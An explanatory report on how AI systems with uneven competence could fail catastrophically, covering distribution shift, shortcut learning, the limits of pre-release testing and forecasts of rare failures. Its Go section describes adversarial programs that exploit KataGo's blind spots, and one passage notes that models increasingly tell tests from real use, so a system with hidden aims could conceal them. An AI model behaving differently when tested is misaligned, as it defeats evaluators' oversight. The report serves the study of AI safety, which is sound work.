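# How widely used AI systems with uneven competence could fail catastrophically

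## What uneven competence is and how it becomes a public danger

An AI system has uneven competence when it performs strongly on some tasks and fails at others that people judge similar or easier. For a single user, the failures are mostly a nuisance. When many institutions depend on the same system, one weakness can cause errors in all of them at once.

Two results from one week in November 2026 show how uneven AI competence can be. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the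 steps were valid. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), published on November 24, reports how 18 AI models did on 544 elementary questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong.

Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and they looked for failures that would strike people as absurd. The mug question is therefore not typical of everyday use, and the scores don't measure how often models fail at ordinary work. They still show that the best systems of late 2026 have such gaps.

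Particular errors rarely last. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model read 13.3% of analogue clock faces correctly in September 2025 and 66.7% a year later, compared with 89.1% for people. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. Two leading models scored below 1% in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test makers' harness (the software that connects a model to its task) and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

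The business professor Ethan Mollick goes further in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). After trying Anthropic's newest model, he wrote that its unevenness was "no longer about simple errors" and now lay in taste and judgment. The mug question came out two weeks later, so simple errors had not vanished everywhere. They were still a problem especially with images, which account for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded. Both findings can be right, because Mollick set long creative and business projects, while Kelly and colleagues searched for failures. More important here, Mollick observed that the model fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it but had not noticed any of them unprompted.

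### Training data, distribution shift and brittle failure

Most modern AI systems learn their skills from a large collection of examples, called training data. A program adjusts the system's internal numbers little by little until its outputs fit the examples. How well the system handles a new input depends heavily on how closely that input resembles the examples. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a system and those it receives in use. An off-distribution input is unlike anything used in training or testing.

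In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) tested a small language model on the 15 puzzle, a case small enough to inspect completely. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square, and the player slides the tiles until they are in order. Bhatia used a conventional algorithm to solve a million randomly scrambled boards, then trained the model, which has the same general design as the one behind ChatGPT, to predict the algorithm's next move. On 3,000 new random boards, the model reproduced the algorithm's solution move for move 2,996 times and solved two of the remaining four by another route.

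Then Bhatia gave it a board one move from solved. The model played a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It lost in the same way on a board that was already solved, where the right response was to stop. It had given its initial wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The failure went unnoticed because the training and test boards were random. A random board is nearly always thoroughly scrambled, and only about one in three million is within twenty moves of solved, so a million training boards probably included none of these easy ones. The test was also likely to miss them, since a sample of 3,000 random boards would include one only about once in a thousand such tests. The score of 99.9% was accurate for random boards but did not reveal the failure on easy ones.

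This is a brittle failure, a sharp drop in performance after a small or unfamiliar change in the input, often with no sign of trouble. Bhatia's easy boards were unfamiliar, but the change can also be trivial, as in an example that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. A boy picks 44 kiwis one day, 58 the next and 88 on the third, and five of the last batch are rather small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tried did substantially worse on school problems when they added an irrelevant remark like this.

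Bhatia's model is a toy trained on a single source of data, and its gap is much larger than one would expect in a commercial product. The gap is also far easier to find, because mathematicians have sorted all 10,461,394,944,000 arrangements of the puzzle by difficulty, which let Bhatia see exactly where the training data ran out. Nobody has done the same for medical cases or the states of a power grid.

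### The word "jagged"

The literature usually calls this pattern "jagged". Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 study of management consultants working with AI. The frontier is an uneven border between what AI can and can't do well, so two tasks that seem equally difficult can lie on opposite sides of it. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence". *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes his remark that some things work extremely well and others fail badly, and "it's not always obvious which is which".

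Karpathy contrasted the uneven competence of AI systems with that of people, whose abilities tend to grow together from birth to adulthood. Mitchell notes that a person's skill at one thing therefore often predicts their skill at similar things, which is not true of AI systems. Professional licensing relies on this pattern in people, so an examiner who has watched a candidate handle hard cases does not also test basic skills such as counting.

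By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had also adopted the word "jagged". The report was written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It applies the word to systems that excel at difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as counting objects in an image or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. It also describes how performance varies between users. In one study it cites, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A product that is dependable where its makers tried it can therefore perform poorly where somebody else installs it.

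The same model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on the next attempt, so the frontier metaphor is misleading in suggesting a fixed line between the tasks a model can do and those it can't.

### Average and worst-case performance

Kelly and colleagues measured that inconsistency. They grouped their questions into families of four close variants and compared two scores. The "ceiling" measures whether a model succeeds at least once in several attempts, and the "floor" measures whether it is right every time, across repeated runs and across the variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and reached 100% on the ceiling, but they averaged 85.8% on the floor. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

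The two scores diverge as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of succeeding every time is pⁿ. If p is 0.97 and n is 100, at least one success is practically certain, but the chance that all 100 attempts succeed is below 5%.

Which measure of performance matters depends on how much harm a mistake can do. The short essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) contrasts scientific work that is easy to check with systems that act over a wide domain where a mistake can do irreversible harm. In the first case, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a single correct proof settles the question and the failed attempts can be discarded. In the second, the successes don't make up for the failure, so worst-case performance is what matters.

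Assuming that failures are independent is optimistic, because real failures cluster. An imaginary system might be right in 99.9% of ordinary cases but wrong in 90% of cases during a certain kind of emergency. If emergencies supply one case in ten thousand, its overall average is 99.89%, which is hard to distinguish from the score of a system without the weakness. Average performance weights each kind of input by how often it occurs, while worst-case performance is the result on the inputs where the system does worst. Bhatia's puzzle model scores 99.9% on average and zero in the worst case. A distribution shift changes the weights, so inputs that were rare become common and the old average no longer applies.

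*On Jaggedness* also argues against focusing on a system's weakest skill. If abilities are very uneven, then by the time the weakest one matches a person's, the others will be far beyond human level, and anyone who judged the technology by its weakest skill will have underestimated it for years. This is a sound warning about forecasting, but the weakest skill still matters for safety, because an institution that relies on the system today is exposed to that weakness now.

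The essay's other suggestion is more relevant to safety. In its toy model, a job's productivity is the product of the productivity on each task, so doing one task badly lowers the productivity of the whole job. If people can easily split up the job and give each task to the human or machine that does it better, the weakness does little harm. This works when someone can tell in advance which tasks the human should do. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Metz interviewed, doubts that people generally can: "There are gaps, and we don't always know where the gaps are."

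### Accidents and catastrophes

In this report, a catastrophe means mass casualties or the prolonged loss of an essential service over a wide area. A missed diagnosis, a bankrupt trading firm or an afternoon without card payments does not qualify. The claim that AI systems could permanently harm humanity, for example through extinction or a collapse without recovery, is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

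The concern here is accidents. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and among malfunctions they distinguish reliability problems from loss of control. Uneven competence is a reliability problem, and it becomes a systemic risk when enough people depend on the same system. Misuse involves someone who intends harm. In loss of control, a system acts outside human direction, in some scenarios because it pursues aims that it conceals. An accident requires neither malicious intent nor concealed aims. For example, Bhatia's model had learned to continue solutions to scrambled boards, and it kept doing so when given a board that was already solved.

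An attacker who discovers a gap can deliberately supply the input that triggers it, and the resulting failure is the same one that bad luck would have produced. Hidden aims make a larger practical difference because they undermine testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a system with hidden aims could exploit this to conceal them. The puzzle model, by contrast, would have failed an easy board in any test that included one.

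### Six steps from a gap to a catastrophe

A gap in competence leads to catastrophe only when several other conditions are also present. For example, many water utilities might use the same AI model to set disinfectant doses from sensor readings.

1. The model has a gap. It sets the dose too low when ash from wildfires has washed into a reservoir, because ash-laden water uses up disinfectant faster. Developers could close the gap with data from past fires, if they thought of it.
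2. Tests miss it. The vendor tests on records from ordinary years. A tester who deliberately looked for strange years might catch the fault.
3. Trust extends over the gap. After two good years the utilities stop having chemists check the doses at night. Routine spot checks would keep that trust tied to evidence.
4. Many deployments share it. A hundred utilities run the same model, so they have the same weakness. Some could choose a system of a different design.
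5. An event triggers it. A severe fire season is followed by heavy rain across the whole region. The utilities cannot stop the rain, but they could switch to manual dosing when the forecast arrives.
6. Detection or fallback fails. The model reports high confidence, no separate instrument measures the treated water, and the staff who could set doses by hand have left. An independent meter and a practised crew would turn the episode into a bad night.

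If all six steps go wrong, a region may lose safe tap water for weeks. People can interrupt the chain at any step, and they often do. For example, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended.

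Different product names can hide shared weaknesses. *The Carwash Test, Part II* asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. Driving is the only sensible answer, because the car has to get there too. With the "thinking" setting off, four versions of OpenAI's GPT gave the same wrong answer, word for word, so a customer who switched between them for a second opinion would not have got a different answer.

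The six steps also affect one another, so multiplying six small probabilities as if they were independent can badly understate the risk. A monitor built from the same data as the system it watches may share the system's gap, in which case steps one and six fail together. Repairing some gaps can also make the remaining ones more dangerous. If a developer removes nine gaps out of ten, users see a longer run of correct outputs and may dismiss the staff who would have caught the tenth.

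## Why highly capable systems fail sharply on some inputs

Many different internal rules can fit the same training examples or earn the same reward, but some fail on inputs that training barely covered. Bhatia's puzzle model, for example, failed on easy boards. Researchers have traced sharp failures to misleading cues in the data, chance differences between models with equal scores, and too few training examples of rare cases. They also suspect that some failures come from rewards that favour skills a computer can grade.

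### Misleading cues

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in later use. Mitchell describes a medical example in The Yale Review. In 2018, researchers reported on a neural network (a program loosely inspired by the brain) that was highly accurate at classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Rulers appeared often in the photographs of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones, and the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

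The ruler was useful evidence in that collection of photographs, so training didn't discourage the network from relying on it. Relying on it would also have raised the network's score in a test on more photographs from the same collection. But the network could raise false alarms in a clinic that photographed every lesion with a ruler, and it could miss cancers in a clinic that never used one.

Language models can pick up shortcuts from text. School word problems rarely contain a number that the pupil should ignore, so a rule such as "use every number" usually works. This may explain the failures on the kiwi problem, where a typical mistake is to subtract the five small kiwis and answer 185 instead of 190. *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper by Apple researchers, reported that adding irrelevant details like the kiwis' size cut performance by up to 65%.

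The best models of late 2026 probably do much better. The top five in the test by Kelly and colleagues got nearly all of its elementary questions right on a single try. But the car-wash question suggests that some of the weakness remains, since the short distance is a misleading cue for walking. Neither test compares the same problem with and without the extra remark, as Apple did, so neither shows the size of any remaining drop in accuracy.

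### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks might reach the same score at classifying skin lesions in photographs from the original collection, even if one relies on rulers in the images and the other on the lesions' borders. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several solutions fit the data and do equally well on the test, and which one the training produces depends partly on chance.

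In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 image classifiers with the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The classifiers had almost identical scores on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied much more on pixelated ones.

Retraining a system may therefore change which inputs it fails on without changing its score. Users who had learned from experience where the old version failed would then be relying on outdated knowledge.

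### Rare cases and the Go programs

Most training reduces average error, and a case that turns up once in a million examples barely affects the average. Collecting more data of the same kind helps slowly, because ten million examples would contain about ten such cases, and they might differ from one another in ways that matter.

The best-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

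The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped the trick by adding a rule that forbade early passing. Yet the patched KataGo was about as strong as the unpatched one in normal play, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it.

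When the researchers trained an attacker against the patched version, it found a different winning strategy, which they called the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring, and the attacker captures all of it. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

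The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues report that human experts used its strategy to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. Defending against the strategy is even easier for people, since an experienced player can explain the danger to a novice.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its practice games in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines the results and tests two further countermeasures.

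| Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|
| Start a small share of practice games from hand-made ring positions | The original attacker stopped winning, but a retrained one won up to 92% of games |
| Run nine rounds in which KataGo trains against the latest attacker and the attacker then retrains | KataGo beat the earlier attackers, but the final attacker won up to 90% |
| Build a new Go program on a vision transformer, a network design that relates distant parts of the board directly | A retrained attacker won 78% |

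Each round of practice protected KataGo against the attackers it had already faced, but a newly trained attacker could still find a variation that worked. To human players, the variations looked much alike and were equally easy to answer. KataGo's developer had suspected that the weakness came from the program's original design, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches. Since the vision transformer version had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the self-play training instead. A program that plays only against itself may rarely explore positions outside its own style of play.

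Looking further ahead helped KataGo resist attacks, but not reliably. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same research, reports that one new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, but 27% when KataGo examined sixteen times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the stronger May 2024 version with the same larger search. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and loses a much larger fight as a result.

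*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined the two network designs and reduced the original attack's success from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, it tested the network on positions from 24 existing games and did not train a new attacker against it. Earlier countermeasures had failed when new attackers were trained against them. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes work on particular blind spots as continuing through 2025, and KataGo released stronger versions in March and April 2026. Greater strength in normal games is weak evidence that the vulnerability is fixed, because KataGo was already superhuman when the attack was discovered.

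People have also found other ways to compete with KataGo. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that, with a two-stone head start, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game of a match against KataGo in July 2026 and won the next two. No professional had beaten KataGo in an official game before, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). The result concerns KataGo's general strength and doesn't show whether the ring weakness remains.

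Such weaknesses should be easy to remove in Go, because the rules are fixed, a computer can generate unlimited practice games, and researchers knew exactly which mistake they wanted to prevent. Tseng and colleagues still think a full repair may be possible, because protecting a program against any one known attack takes little computing power. Finding new attacks to practise on took 18 times as much computing power as the repairs. Hospitals and power companies have no comparable way to generate the rare cases they face.

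### Rewards that a computer can check

In recent years, developers have relied heavily on training in which a program grades a model's answers. The model tries a mathematics problem or a coding task many times. The program checks which attempts give the right number or pass the tests, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. No one can write an equally dependable checker for a tactful letter or a sensible treatment plan, so training on those tasks needs human judgments or a less reliable automatic grader.

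The Chinese company DeepSeek published an example in January 2025. It trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and a required format, not for clarity. The model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

It is less certain whether this kind of training makes models more uneven overall. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may, but does not include an experiment. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues more broadly that AI improves fastest where both training data and tests are plentiful. Text records people's conclusions much more often than how they noticed a mistake or decided to change course, so models get few examples of those skills.

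Mineault and colleagues illustrate this with a small programming task. They asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, to build a web page for practising three simple chess endings. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, with pieces the user could drag around the board, but they often filled the page with impossible positions. In one case, the code already included a chess library that could have detected the error, but the model didn't use it to check the positions. Automatic checks during training evidently don't guarantee that a model will check its own work later.

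### Two ways to describe unevenness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a capability profile that compares a model with people on each of a range of tasks. For task i, take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ, a measure of how much people differ from one another:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

A result of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the human average. To stop extreme results from dominating, the researchers cap each value at a limit C, for example 3 in either direction. Their jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of these values across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

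J = √[(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²]

A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task, has an index of zero. In a worked example with only two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in contest mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average in both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, and the index fell to 0.91.

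A falling index can mean that a model is becoming more even as its weak skills catch up, or that its strong skills exceed what the test can measure. The mathematics test had little room left for improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 available points, and a perfect score would have been only 2.50 standard deviations above average. The visual score could rise much further. The cap has a similar effect because the index ignores any progress beyond it.

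The index compares broad skills. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, instead explains how performance can vary between tasks that seem close together. Gans arranges all tasks along a line and scatters points along it at random, each marking a task that the system answers correctly. For a task between two of these points, the system has to estimate the answer from its neighbours. If the points are at a and b, the expected squared error at task x is

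(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at the two points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Competence is therefore high where points are close together and low in the middle of long gaps.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe would approve the bridge based on the 5-metre average, then spend most of the crossing on unsafe spans. Someone who could see the supports would use only the short spans, but Gans argues that most AI users can't see the supports.

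Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In this model, scaling up a system reduces its errors without making its competence any more even. This assumes the new supports are spread evenly along the line. In practice, developers add training data where customers complain or where a computer can grade the answers, so some gaps may close quickly while others hardly change.

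### Uneven skill in people

People also have gaps in their knowledge. Morris and colleagues account for this by using human performance as the baseline for their index, so a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people counts as perfectly even.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude from a review of the research that human experts often misjudge how confident they should be but typically recognise the limits of their competence. Language models recognise their limits much less reliably.

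Memory is probably part of the explanation. A heart surgeon remembers that she has never operated on a brain, so she refers the patient to someone else. A language model has no comparable record of the subjects its training data covered thinly. Mineault and colleagues also point to people's habit of monitoring their own performance, as when a student starts working harder after a bad mark halfway through a course.

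### Whether the gaps are closing

Many specific gaps have closed quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Gains in reading clocks and solving unfamiliar puzzles were similarly fast. Margondai and colleagues find that AI systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or passing it within one or two years.

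These gains do not establish that the weakest skills are catching up with the strongest. Percentages make convergence look likely because a skill at 95% can gain only five more points, while a skill at 5% can gain 95. Google DeepMind's AI systems earned 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 35 in 2025. That left only seven points to gain, but AI systems went on to research problems, which the contest score does not measure. The manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 contained solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch.

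Some weak skills also remain very weak. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Weak skills are improving at different speeds. Those that developers can test cheaply on a computer have often gained more percentage points than skills that were already strong, while physical work has lagged. The strongest skills have kept improving beyond what earlier tests can measure.

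Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that a leading model could complete 50% of the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, measured by how long the task takes a person. Mineault and colleagues found that the length models could complete 80% of the time remained about a fifth of that throughout, or roughly three hours for Mythos.

That ratio reflects how the risk of failure changes during a task. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the ratio would be about 0.32. A lower ratio means that the risk declines as the work goes on. The ratio for people is about 0.04, so their risk declines much more steeply. Mineault and colleagues attribute this partly to people's ability to notice and correct their mistakes. The newer models make fewer errors at each step, but their unchanged ratio suggests that they are still worse than people at recovering from errors.

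## Why testing before release misses rare failures

As models improve, their remaining failures become rarer, and finding them takes larger tests. A test that finds no failures only sets an upper limit on how often the system can plausibly fail on inputs like those tested, and that limit falls slowly as the number of test inputs grows.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on any given input with an unknown probability p, and a tester tries n inputs chosen independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean result would be very unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against large values of p. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance of a clean result falls to 5%:

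(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three": after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At a million decisions a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't distinguish zero from 300. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 3 million tests without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6 a day.

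### Test cases that differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that test cases come from the same conditions the system will meet in use. A distribution shift breaks that assumption. For example, a model for running a power grid might get half of its decisions wrong during ice storms. If one in ten million of the vendor's test cases came from an ice storm, three million tests would show no errors about 86% of the time. In a bad winter, ice storms might supply one decision in a thousand, and the model would then make 500 errors per million decisions.

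Catching this fault with 95% probability would take about 60 million tests of the same kind. A tester who thought to simulate ice storms could catch it with similar probability in five simulations.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment. They knew of no way to calculate software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so a long failure-free record is weaker evidence after a repair. AI developers face this problem every few months, when they replace their models.

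Organisations that choose a system by its benchmark score have a related problem, because their tasks differ from the benchmark's. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models the effect of this difference. In the model, an organisation's loss exceeds the benchmark's loss exactly when the tasks it uses the system for most are those the system handles worst.

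A system's error rate on a benchmark can differ from the rate a firm sees, because the firm's mix of tasks may be different. Suppose a benchmark is half letters, where a system errs 1% of the time, and half invoices, where it errs 9% of the time. Its error rate on the benchmark is 5%, but it would be 7.4% at a firm whose work is 80% invoices and 2.6% at one whose work is 80% letters. Since the gap is predictable, Gans suggests that buyers audit their own mix of tasks before committing, and that providers publish results by category so that buyers can reweight them.

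Reweighting can't help with work that the benchmark leaves out. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a newsletter summary of a study of tests for AI agents, reports that the tests together covered 56.5% of work activities. Models that score well on benchmarks can also fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two models that lead its index of capabilities.

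### Earlier findings on life-critical software

Engineers ran into the limits of testing decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Civil aviation commonly required less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail about once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

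Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough, because the common faults appear early and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, about twelve times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. They also cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

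A developer's good record adds less assurance than one might expect. If someone starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed all n times it is used, a standard formula puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good products in a row, that is 11/12, or about 92%.

These results apply to some AI systems more than others. Butler and Finelli calculate that the same target needs only 1.3 years of testing if a system takes one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. Many AI systems each make few decisions, and developers can test copies in parallel. But somebody has to check whether each answer is right. At one minute per answer, 3 million tests would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. An automatic grader is faster, but may fail on the same inputs as the system.

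Butler and Finelli saw two options and disliked both. Engineers could lower the reliability requirement to a level that tests can measure, or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. Aviation's software guidelines followed the second option. They set no numerical target for software errors, because no method could verify one, and relied on good engineering practice and documentation.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the rest of the system so that safety doesn't depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure could support that figure, by the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini also recommended simple designs, small changes to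 trusted products, and safety functions in separate subsystems that engineers can check in isolation.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Time horizons and reliability

Time horizons, a popular measure of AI progress, describe a much lower level of reliability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's 50% horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that public models have horizons of up to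 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

A hospital or power company would want to know which tasks the model completes 99.9% of the time. One can try to read this off the curve that METR fits to each model's results, which has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

P(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is 50%), and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Mythos, h was about 16 hours in spring 2026, and the 80% horizon was about a fifth of that, which makes β about 0.86. With these values, P(t) is 99.9% for a 19-second task. But a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for failure times, puts 99.9% at 5 seconds when drawn through the same two points. Both figures are extrapolated, and the data at 50% and 80% aren't enough to tell which is more accurate.

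METR doesn't even report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Its evaluations consist of about a thousand runs, six on each task. By the rule of three, a thousand flawless runs would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, which is three times the limit for 99.9% reliability.

Task length is also a poor guide to which tasks will fail. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, had mixed results on another third, and failed every time on the rest, so retrying those would not help.

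*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. That makes it riskier still to extend a smooth curve down to tasks of a few seconds. Even the 50% time horizons of strong models are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

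The rate of improvement is better established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how human completion times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If they do, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 99.9% horizon of 19 seconds would reach an hour in a little over two years. Reliability may improve quickly, but an institution that needs 99.9% reliability today can't infer it from a horizon of 27 hours.

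### Searching for failures

Testers can find rare failures much faster by searching for them than by waiting for them to turn up by chance. The program trained to attack KataGo, for example, exposed a weakness that ordinary games had not revealed.

Searching for failures is a poor way to estimate how often they will occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss important ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early. For instance, training the Go program KataGo against known attacks left it vulnerable to new variations.

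### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model's answer to the same query varies between attempts, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if repeated a thousand times. The researchers estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each query in the test and look at how it grows among the riskiest queries.

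Suppose the worst 1% of queries have at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance of a bad answer, and the worst 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the method assumes it keeps shrinking by that factor with every tenfold step in rarity. The next exponents are 2.25 and 1.69, so the worst query in 100,000 would have about a 2% chance of a bad answer. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten worst queries in the test.

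They tried this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, they did so 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole set of queries.

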